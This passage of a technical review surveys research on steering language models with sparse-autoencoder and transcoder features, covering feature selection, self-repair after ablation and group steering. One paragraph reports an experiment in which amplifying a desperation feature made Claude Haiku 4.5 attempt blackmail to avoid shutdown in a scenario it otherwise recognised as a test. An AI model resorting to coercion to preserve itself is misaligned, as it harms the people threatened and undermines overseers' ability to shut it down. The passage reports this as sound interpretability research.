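Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their filtered results with AxBench's reported ones. But the strictest filter multiplied their own unfiltered score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the gap between their filtered score and AxBench's existed before filtering. They suggest that their higher baseline could come from different instructions, which they had to resample because AxBench hadn't released its own, or from the instability of a language model as judge. They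 also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while AxBench used a GPT-4o model.

The filter also removes concepts from the average, because each feature comes with a concept, and when a feature falls below the threshold, its concept is left out too. Someone who wants to steer towards that concept learns that the feature is a poor choice but doesn't get a better one. The competing methods in AxBench, some of which train on examples of each concept, were scored on the full set of concepts, so the filtered SAE scores are hard to compare with theirs.

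The filtering results still show that features in the same dictionary differ greatly in how well they steer. The same could be true of transcoder features, but Arad and colleagues only studied SAEs on the residual stream. Computing output scores for transcoder features would test this with little compute, since each score takes a single run of the model. If the features with high output scores also had much higher FADE scores, the low averages would come largely from features that don't promote their own tokens. If those features still scored near zero on FADE, something else would have to explain the low averages.

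### Wrong feature or wrong label

A feature may steer well towards something other than its label. *Steering LLMs?* tests a way of getting better labels from the tags, such as "baseball", that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange forums. A tag matches a feature if the feature is active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag but not in other posts. For each forum, the method discards features with low output scores and keeps the 50 best matches. It also chooses a steering strength for each feature.

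On several forums, these features did about as well on AxBench's measures as the reported result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Surprisingly, leaving out the output-score filter made only a modest difference. The other selection steps use only activations, so in this case the text that activates a feature predicts its effect fairly well.

This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who conclude that activations are of little use for finding features that steer. The results may differ because the two methods look for different kinds of feature. A tag applies to a whole post, so a feature that matches it has to stay active through much of a text on that topic. A text about baseball usually stays about baseball, so a baseball feature should promote the same topic that activates it. This doesn't hold for a feature that detects a single word, because the next word is usually a different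 one.

Better labels explained only part of the improvement. The features this method chose still steered better than random ones when both groups kept their original Neuronpedia labels. The judge also made mistakes, sometimes giving a concept score of 0 to text that clearly matched the label. Low steering scores can therefore come from the choice of feature, the label or the judge.

### Do better descriptions go with better steering?

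Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared 90 SAEs they trained on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score each SAE's interpretability, they had a language model describe features from examples, then measured how accurately it could use the descriptions to predict which new passages activate each feature. They also scored each SAE on steering, following AxBench's procedure with 100 of its features.

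They then looked at every pair of SAEs and checked whether the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. Without ties, their measure of agreement is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The result was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so about 65% of pairs agreed. Agreement was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active features per token. It was −0.22 for those with about 520, though the confidence interval included zero.

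This comparison between dictionaries shows that SAEs with better descriptions steer slightly better on average. It does not show whether the best-described features within one SAE are the ones that steer. That question arises for FADE because it only steers features whose inputs are described reasonably accurately.

Wang and colleagues also propose a new way to select features. They steer each feature and measure how much the log-probability of the model's top next token changes, whichever token that is. They then choose features that cause large changes in either direction. On Gemma-2-2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with selection by output score and 0.328 with the new method. All three scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

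Their main result is a 52.52% improvement over selection by output score, but this is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Dividing the new method's scores by those from output-score selection gives an average improvement of about 30% across the three models. They also tested several groups of selected features and kept the best one for each SAE, which tends to raise the result.

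After selection, the agreement between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two is wider among the features that steer best. But they compared the steering scores of the selected features with the interpretability score of the whole SAE. A weaker relationship is unsurprising when the two scores cover different sets of features. To support their conclusion, they would need to measure how interpretable the selected features are.

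### Two features for green

Two features can look alike on both the input and the output side and still have different effects. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes such a pair from a cross-layer transcoder. Both are active on the same token in a question about the colour of grass. They are in similar middle layers, they activate on similar text about green in computer code, and the tokens they promote most are all related to green.

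When the researchers inhibited one of the two features, by multiplying its activation by a negative number, the model's answer changed from "Green" to "Red". Inhibiting the other did not change the answer. This second feature was connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, which programmers use to specify colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited the second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

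A feature that has no effect on one prompt can determine the answer on another. A researcher who had asked only about grass might have concluded that the second feature was inert, or that the first was compensating for it. As with the coffee features at different layers, similar descriptions did not mean the features were redundant. The two green features were active at the same time but supplied information for different purposes, and neither could replace the other.

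Goel and colleagues use target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) to find a feature's connections. Many pairs of transcoder features have a large fixed dot product by accident, even though the two features are never active together. TWERA therefore weights each dot product by how much the two features are active together in real text. Suppose a feature for green has the same dot product, 0.5, with a feature for hex codes and a feature for cooking. If the green feature's activation averages 4 on text that activates the hex feature and 0 on text that activates the cooking feature, the weighted connections are 2 and 0. Golimblevskaia and colleagues caution that the results depend on the dataset used to compute the averages.

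Goel and colleagues tested whether these connections help to predict steering. They assembled 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature had an effect on a given prompt. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one, and measured

$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{rank of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

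This is 0 if the correct feature always comes first, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Activating text | 0.457 |
| Activating text and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The ranking was barely better than guessing with activating text alone. Using all the information gave a score of 0.355, which puts the correct feature at position 2.4 out of five on average, compared with 3 for guessing. The improvement is modest and, with only 10 groups, could easily change in a larger test. Repeating each ranking with the features in different orders reduces order effects but doesn't add new cases. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as preliminary experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

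### Effects that change with the prompt

The green features affect different questions differently, but each seems to have a recognisable subject. Other features may not promote any fixed set of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "value-like" features, which carry stable information such as the country a city belongs to, from "pointer-like" features, which support an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. A copying feature should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

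To measure this, they removed one SAE feature at a time at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and recorded how every logit changed. They repeated this on up to 64 prompts per feature where the feature was active. If $v_i$ is the direction of the change on prompt $i$, scaled to length 1, the consistency of the feature's effect over $n$ prompts is the average similarity between pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

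A value near 1 means removing the feature changes the logits in nearly the same direction every time. A low value can mean the effects are scattered, or that they follow a more complicated pattern. Hoang and colleagues therefore also looked for effects that lie along one line but in opposite directions, form separate clusters, or vary within a few dimensions.

Across four tasks and three SAEs, only 3 of 239 pointer-like features had one consistent effect. In 74 cases the effects were diffuse, and in 159 they fitted none of the categories. The features still mattered for the tasks. In one case, removing nine of them together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at about 94% on average.

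Value-like features were more structured but still rarely had a single effect. Of the 10,632 with enough data, 25 had one consistent direction. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% had effects confined to a few dimensions. The label "value-like" is loose, because for one SAE the selection method picked 12,900 of about 65,000 features as relevant to a city's country.

A steering test can miss features like these even when they are important to the model. FADE checks every continuation for the same concept, and the output score checks for tokens from one fixed list after one prompt. Neither can detect a copying feature whose effect depends on what there is to copy, and a random sentence may contain nothing to copy. Such features can score low even without redundancy.

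But the results may exaggerate how much a feature's effects vary under steering. Hoang and colleagues removed features at their natural strength, whereas strong steering might overwhelm the differences between prompts. They also studied only layer 12 of one model. Features in later layers have fewer layers between them and the logits, so their effects would probably be more consistent.

### Single features with large effects

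Some single features steer very well. The best-known is Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which made a model bring up the bridge in its answers. Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, give an earlier example from GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. Previous researchers had made the model's output angry by adding the difference between its activations on "Anger" and "Calm". Conmy and Nanda found an SAE feature for anger that made up only 16% of the total feature activation on the last token of "Anger". Adding its decoder direction alone produced more angry vocabulary than adding the full vector, for the same damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. The most angry words appeared when the feature was added at just over 30 times its original activation.

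The same approach failed for weddings. The SAE had several features clearly related to the topic, including two for the word "wedding", but a vector built from the interpretable features steered much worse than the original vector. Adding features from the contrasting prompt improved it a lot, though Conmy and Nanda couldn't explain why. A close match between a feature's description and the desired topic therefore doesn't guarantee that the feature will steer well.

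Goel and colleagues also asked about the colour of a sapphire. Three features looked relevant to blue, but the answer changed, to "red", only when they inhibited the feature for naming the colour. They also tested features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which an AI assistant could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. Only one of the candidate features made it attempt blackmail when turned up. That feature was connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for talking about it.

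These cases show that redundancy doesn't always make single features weak. The colour examples are especially relevant because similar features were active when one was turned down. If the similar features had been duplicates, they should have kept the answer unchanged.

However, a cross-layer transcoder might show stronger effects than the transcoders that Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested. One of its features can write to several later layers, so inhibiting it may remove contributions that would otherwise be split among features at different layers. Multiplying a feature's activation by a negative number also pushes the model in the opposite direction, in addition to removing the feature's contribution. And a one-word answer can change after a fairly small shift in the logits, whereas FADE requires the concept to appear in previously unrelated text.

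We also can't infer what a typical feature does from these examples, because researchers chose them for their effects. Goel and colleagues built their groups so that each contained one feature that worked, and they don't report how many sets of similar features had none. If 1% of 16,000 transcoder features steered perfectly and the rest did nothing, researchers could find 160 impressive examples even though the average FADE score would be 0.01.

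## Self-repair after a component is removed

Later parts of the model can also offset a feature's effect on the output. When they do this after an ablation, researchers call it self-repair. Self-repair is easy to mistake for duplication because both can make an important component look unimportant.

A duplicate already makes the same contribution as the ablated component and doesn't change after the ablation, while a compensating component changes its contribution in response. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, which stands at 10. If another head also adds 2, removing the first lowers the logit by the full 2, to 8, though the model may still give the right answer. If a later MLP responds to the removal by adding 1.5, the logit only falls to 9.5.

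Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn this difference into a measurement. They start from a component's direct effect (DE), which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token if every later component stays as it was. Then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A component that merely duplicates the head gives a self-repair of zero, because its contribution doesn't change when the head is ablated.

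By this definition, the SAE features that Cho and colleagues call "locally redundant" are closer to duplicates, because the researchers measured each word's rank at the layer where they removed the feature, before any later component could respond.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Rushing and Nanda trace the first observation of self-repair to *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to". In this task, called indirect object identification, the right answer is "Anna". A few attention heads, the "name movers", copy that name to the output. When the researchers ablated them, other heads, which they called "backup name movers", began to copy the name. The ablation also weakened the "negative name movers", which normally lower the logit of the right name.

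On more general text, backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation, even though the word "backup" suggests that they normally do nothing. Rushing and Nanda also report that these heads start moving names when an experimenter gives them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they removed one layer's attention or MLP output at a time, replacing it with its value on other prompts, and measured how much the logit of the model's top token fell. They compared this drop with the layer's direct effect.

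Removing most layers lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, although the drop should be at least that large, and larger if later layers depend on the removed one. On one prompt, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs also lowered the top token's logit less than they had before the ablation.

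At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated attention layer explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated. Almost all of this compensation came from MLPs that subtracted less.

McGrath and colleagues describe the two responses with a toy model in which a component $x$ normally equals $u$, and a later component adds $f$ to it. I.e. the output is $y = x + f$. The table sets $u$ to 1 and adds a duplicate for comparison:

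| Later component | $f$ before removal | $f$ after removal | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing $x$ leaves the output unchanged whether there is a backup or complete erasure. Turning $x$ up would distinguish the two. If $x$ rises to 5 and erasure still cancels it completely, $f$ becomes −5 and the output stays at 0. A backup that only makes up for a shortfall would do nothing, so the output would rise to 5. Erasure therefore interferes with steering more than a backup does.

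### Noisy repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of a single task. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the Pile. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly for heads in later layers, and it was usually incomplete.

Self-repair was also very noisy. When the same head was removed, later components might restore almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token was almost useless for predicting how much the logit would change. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, and described two that contribute to it.

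One is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers the factor to $S'$ and makes everything left in the stream count for more. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it except the normalisation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

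Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 9.5, which rescaling raises to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in length repairs over a third of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

Averaged across many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this figure directional rather than precise. It covers only the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, and they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were extreme.

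The other mechanism is called anti-erasure. Some neurons in late MLPs respond to a head's output by pushing the logit in the opposite direction. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

A few neurons accounted for much of this self-repair. In the last MLP of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the most effective neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied with the text, though. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most effective on more than 16% of tokens.

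Nobody has settled why models repair themselves. McGrath and colleagues ruled out one popular explanation, dropout (a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network), because their model was trained without it. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that each layer refines the current prediction of the next token, so a later head does a job if an earlier one hasn't done it. They also mention evidence against this, including that heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired.

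### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this self-repair comes from how researchers ablate. An ablation compares only two states, with and without the component, so it can't show whether a later component switched on after the loss or had been responding in proportion to the signal all along. They therefore vary the signal gradually.

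In their task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts, such as "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Madrid". They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and kept only the pairs that each model judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 per model. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one.

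In each model they identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that strongly support the right verdict. Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. If the experimenter sets the activation to $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

At $\lambda = +1$ the neuron has its normal activation. At 0 its activation is halfway between its values on the two statements and carries no information about which one the model was given. At −1 the neuron has the activation it would have on the partner statement, so its signal is inverted.

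Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to 4 is a dose of 0 for both. Zero ablation sets it to 0. On the true statement, this is a dose of −2, which goes well past inverting the signal. On the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which makes the "false" signal stronger than normal. An experimenter who uses zero ablation may therefore think they have removed the neuron when they have actually reversed or amplified its signal.

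Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but a pair whose two activations differ only slightly can get a large dose. Replacing the activation with one from a random prompt gives a random dose.

To see how a later unit responds, Ahmad and colleagues use one intervention inside another:

1. They set the core to dose $\lambda$ on the statement and to the mirror-image value on its partner.
2. They record the later unit's activation on the partner.
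3. They put that activation into the run on the original statement and measure how far the margin falls.

The fall is the unit's contribution, $E(\lambda)$. It is positive if the unit supports the right verdict at that dose and negative if the unit works against that verdict. Both runs on the original statement use the same dose, so the damage from changing the core cancels out. At a dose of 0, the core is identical on both statements, so anything the unit still contributes must come from sources other than the core.

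### Counterweights and relays

Between +1 and −1, the contribution is close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The term "own" is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. If $\gamma$ is negative, the unit contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. They call a unit with positive $\gamma$ a relay. It passes on the core's signal, so it contributes less as that signal weakens.

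These are the fitted values for three neurons, with the contributions they imply:

| Neuron | own | $\gamma$ | $\lambda = +1$ | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, layer 31, no. 8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |
| Mistral, layer 24, no. 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| Qwen, layer 27, no. 15192 | 0.149 | 0.049 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.100 |

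Neuron 8773 promotes the word "false". In the normal model it lowers the margin by about 0.79, for true and false statements alike, so it must promote "false" more strongly when the statement is true. When the core's signal disappears, the neuron lowers the margin by only half as much. An ablation study would record this change as 0.4 logits of self-repair, but it is only a reduction in the neuron's existing opposing effect.

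Neuron 4907 is also a counterweight by this definition, but it looks just like a backup because it contributes almost nothing in the normal model and supports the right verdict once the core weakens. The term "counterweight" therefore covers both erasure and backup behaviour, as long as the change is gradual. A duplicate that got its information independently of the core would have a slope of 0.

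Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that the core could influence, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for other units, because the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

The effects also differ greatly in size between Llama and Gemma. In Llama, all 18 reliable slopes were negative, but the steepest was −0.032, while inverting the core lowered the margin by about 2 logits per statement. In Gemma, a single neuron made up for 17% of the loss on true statements and 25% on false ones.

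They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The out-of-sample $R^2$ (1 for perfect predictions) was between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model, and the typical error was about 9% of the range of a unit's contribution. A quadratic through the same three points cut the total squared error by a factor of about six. Beyond −1, most responses level off. The linear "law" is therefore an approximation that works well over a limited range.

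The results are evidence against a sudden switch, at least on average. But the tests compare each line with averages over hundreds of statements, and an average could still change gradually if a unit switched on at a different dose for each statement. Curves for individual statements would show whether this happens.

Ahmad and colleagues applied the same method to GPT-2 small, taking two name movers in layer 9 as the core and measuring the ten heads of the known circuit in layers 10 and 11. Seven heads responded reliably and roughly linearly. All seven were counterweights, including five that earlier researchers had labelled backup name movers. Those five had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a head that lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers weaken.

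One of the negative name movers had a curved response because it received most of the core's signal through that same suppressing head. When the researchers held the suppressing head fixed as part of the core, the name mover's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled, so one compensating head had been masking the response of another.

### How the two accounts fit together

Ahmad and colleagues present their result as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely, but the two accounts have much in common. Anti-erasure neurons oppose the answer in the normal model, and Rushing and Nanda had already found that such neurons were active before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues add that the response is graded, that it can be predicted at new doses, and that some units begin to support the right verdict when the signal is inverted.

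They also have a plausible explanation for the noise. If every ablation gives each prompt a different dose, the repair will vary from prompt to prompt even if each unit's slope is fixed. However, they didn't reanalyse the earlier data to see whether adjusting for dose removes the noise. That would be hard, because the dose depends on having a partner prompt, and an ordinary sentence from the Pile has no obvious partner. Also, even when a slope fits the average over many prompts, individual prompts can vary a lot around it.

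The accounts differ most on normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues checked one counterweight neuron in each of three models and found that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of its response. All three neurons switched from opposition to support, which rescaling can't cause because it multiplies a contribution by a positive number.

This doesn't refute the earlier figure of around 30%. Deleting a head tends to shorten the residual stream, but swapping a neuron's activation for its partner's value removes nothing and may even lengthen it. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and say their check doesn't carry over to deletion. The earlier figure is more relevant for someone who sets a transcoder feature to zero.

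### One neuron with a large share

The same experiments contain evidence against strong redundancy. Llama's core is a single MLP neuron. Inverting it lowered the margin, summed over a true statement and its false partner, by 53%, from 7.78 to 3.67. In the other three models, inverting a pair of neurons lowered it by 54% to 57%.

Inverting a signal does more than remove it, so these percentages can exceed 100%. Inverting everything in the model that distinguishes the two statements would move the margin from 7.78 to −7.78, a loss of 200%. Llama's core neuron accounts for about a quarter of that total.

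A quarter is still a large share for one neuron out of more than 400,000, and it is what remains after any compensation by later components. It is also far above the one or two percent at which duplicates could explain FADE scores near zero.

The task may be unusually favourable because it comes down to one yes-or-no decision at one token, and because the researchers first noticed the core neurons when they saw that true and false statements separate most sharply in them. Other components must also carry plenty of evidence about the right verdict, since the summed margin stayed positive in all four models even with the core inverted.

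### What happens when a feature is turned up

Self-repair after a removal can't directly explain low FADE scores, because the feature is already inactive on most of FADE's random sentences. Self-repair could lower the scores only if later components also damp a signal that the experimenter adds.

If they do, the effect could be large. Suppose later layers cancelled 70% of an added signal, the same share that McGrath and colleagues found they restored after a removal. In the earlier example of the token "river", adding 6 to its logit at every step gave a FADE score of 0.69. With 70% cancelled, the logit would rise by only 1.8, and the score would be about 0.015. Steering a little over three times as hard would bring the score back to 0.69. Proportional damping would therefore look the same as weak steering.

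This is an inference, because Ahmad and colleagues didn't test doses above +1. Their nearest evidence comes from doses below −1, which give the model an exaggerated version of the partner's signal. At a dose of −7, Mistral's neuron 8773 still pushed the verdict back towards the right answer, by about 1.6 logits on average. The straight line predicts 2.4, so the damping continued but didn't grow in proportion to the signal.

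In some models, the whole intervention also had less effect per step as it got stronger. On true statements, the first step away from normal, from +1 to −1, lowered Gemma's margin by 2.85 logits, while the last, from −5 to −7, lowered it by only 0.54. Counterweights may be part of the reason, but the norm of the residual stream also grew, which weakens the effect of any further step. In Llama, where the counterweights were tiny, each step had a slightly larger effect than the one before.

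Rushing and Nanda tested amplification more directly. They multiplied a head's output by 1, 3 or 5 and added it to the residual stream that the same head reads. Some heads then contributed less to the correct token, and the reduction grew with the amount added, so these heads damp a signal that is already present. Other heads contributed more, which reinforces the signal.

None of these results come from transcoder features. Ahmad and colleagues worked with neurons, attention heads and directions obtained by factoring weight matrices, and McGrath and colleagues list a Hydra effect for features as an open question. Damping can't be universal, because Ronge and colleagues changed the text by steering the coffee feature with a coefficient of only 2.

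The weights might show which later units respond most strongly to the core. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction that the core writes with the directions that each later unit reads. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The match predicts the size of the response but not its sign, so it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay. For a transcoder feature, the equivalent would be to compare its decoder direction with the encoder weights of later features.

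To measure the damping, an experimenter would need two steered runs on the same neutral text. In the first, the experimenter freezes every later attention and MLP output at its unsteered value, so the feature can only affect the logits directly. In the second, the later layers run normally. If the concept's logits rise much less in the second run, later components are cancelling the feature's effect. If they rise more, the later layers are adding to that effect, and a low score needs another explanation.

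## Intervening on groups of features

Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggested testing groups of features instead of single ones, but did not try it. If ten features together represent rivers, steering all ten should make the model write about rivers even when steering any one doesn't. But steering ten features also disturbs the model more than steering one, so a group can succeed for reasons other than redundancy.

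### Scoring a group

FADE's formula needs little change. Let $S$ be a set of features with one shared description, such as "names of rivers". Let $R_k(S)$ be the share of continuations that mention a river when an experimenter steers every feature in $S$ at factor $k$. The group's score is

$$F(S) = \frac{\max(\max_k R_k(S) - R_0(S),\; 0)}{1 - R_0(S)}$$

The interaction compares this with the members' separate scores for the same description:

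$$I(S) = F(S) - \sum_{i \in S} F(\{i\})$$

Neither formula is an established metric. Both are extensions of the one that Puri and colleagues published for single features.

A positive interaction seems to show that the features work together, but it can also appear when they act independently. In the toy model of three like features, suppose each adds the same amount to the log-odds of a river, starting from −6 on neutral text. At a single steering strength, the scores are:

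| Added to the log-odds by each feature | One feature | Sum of three | Group | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 1.00 | +0.65 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | −1.99 |

The features don't affect one another in this model. The interaction is positive under weak steering because probability rises at an increasing rate at first, and negative under strong steering because no group can score above 1. Any set of weakly steered features that promote the same concept will probably have a positive interaction, whether or not they are redundant.

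Log-odds avoid this problem. If $\Delta(S)$ is the change in the log-odds of a river at one fixed strength, then

$$I_{\text{logit}}(S) = \Delta(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \Delta(\{i\})$$

is zero in every row of the table. A positive value would mean that the features strengthen one another, perhaps because a later feature needs input from two of them before it activates. A negative value would mean that they interfere, for example because later components damp a large signal more than a small one. Fifty continuations are too few for this version, since the log-odds are undefined when no continuation mentions a river. Using the logit of the token "river" would be easier.

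Noise also distorts the interaction. If it adds 0.01 to every FADE score, it adds 0.10 to the sum for ten features but only 0.01 to the group's score. The interaction is then 0.09 too low, an error larger than most transcoder features' scores.

### Why groups push harder

Suppose the $n$ features in a group all write to the same layer, and an experimenter adds each decoder direction, scaled to length 1, with the same coefficient $c$. The length of the combined push is

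$$\Big\|\sum_{i \in S} c\,d_i\Big\| = c\,\sqrt{n + \sum_{i \ne j} \cos(d_i, d_j)}$$

If each direction also raises the logit of "river" by the same amount, the group raises it $n$ times as much as one feature does. Dividing by the length shows how much of that advantage remains when the group and the single feature push equally hard. For ten features:

| Average cosine similarity | Length of the push, relative to one feature | Effect on "river" at equal length, relative to one feature |
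|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 |

Steering a group of features has an advantage beyond the group's size when its members point in different directions, because the part they share adds up while the rest partly cancels. Near-duplicates have almost no such advantage, which is a problem for the argument from redundancy, since it suggests grouping the features that are most alike. Near-duplicates do belong together in a removal test, because any that remain can keep the output unchanged.

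Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, come close to measuring a group score with controls. They studied three SAE features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. The features were labeled as philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about itself, and wonder. Their decoder directions had cosine similarities between −0.02 and 0.24, so the combined steering vector was 1.91 times as long as the vector for one feature.

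With a coefficient of +500 on all three features, philosophical words such as "consciousness" appeared in 89% of the model's answers to requests for a soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. With the same coefficient on the philosophy feature alone, they appeared in none. But when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen doubled that coefficient, which disturbed the residual stream about as much as steering all three had, the words appeared in 56%. Matching the size of the disturbance therefore removed more than half of the group's advantage. We can't calculate the interaction between the features from this comparison, because it includes only one of the three on its own.

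Neither intervention produced good text. Word variety fell to 0.35 of its normal level for the group and 0.39 for the strongly steered single feature. The usual automatic check for broken text, which looks for repeated words and very short answers, flagged 0% and 2% of the answers, respectively. FADE would probably have counted many of these answers as successes.

With all three features turned down to −500, 7 of 72 answers kept the layout of a recipe or a set of instructions but filled it with meaningless codes. The same happened in 1 of 90 answers when the philosophy feature alone was turned down with a matched push, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Five other groups of three features, chosen for being active on ordinary requests and matched for push, never produced the codes in 360 answers, so the effect depended on which features were in the group. These other groups did cause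 other damage, and one made the model loop or break off in 54% of its answers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the push explained most of the difference between steering three features and steering one. Turning down three features at a coefficient of −10 broke 5 of 24 answers to everyday requests, while turning down one at the same coefficient broke none. With a push as large as that of the three together, the single feature broke 3 of 24, which is too close to 5 to tell apart. Pushes of the same size in random directions broke none of 120 answers.

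### Choosing the members

Grouping features by description is the easiest method, but it depends on the descriptions that the test is supposed to check. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, studied groups of features that were active together in Gemma-2-2B. In the groups from prompts about Spain, no feature's description mentioned Spain, so a keyword search would have missed them. Some groups for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland, which a keyword search would have put in the wrong group.

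Similarity between decoder directions is easy to compute and doesn't depend on feature descriptions, but features with similar directions may not share a topic that a person would recognise. Liu and colleagues list the closest neighbours of five features chosen for making text less toxic. A feature for "differing perspectives and values in relationships" had a neighbour about programming errors, with a cosine similarity of 0.44. A feature for strong anger had much more sensible neighbours, including one for profanity, but their similarities were only about 0.2. That is still far above the cosine between random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, which is typically about 0.02.

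Deng and colleagues group features by co-activation. For each prompt, they keep the five most active SAE features on each token at every layer. They link two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlate above 0.9, then discard features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens. The connected sets that remain are their modules. This method finds features that are active on the same tokens, but some of them may only detect the concept. Because these SAEs are trained on the residual stream, a module can also be one early contribution that the SAE at each later layer detects again.

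Grouping features by their downstream effects is closer to what steering measures. An experimenter could use TWERA to find the connections between features, then group those that feed the same later features. The two features for green would be in separate groups, although they look similar by most other measures.

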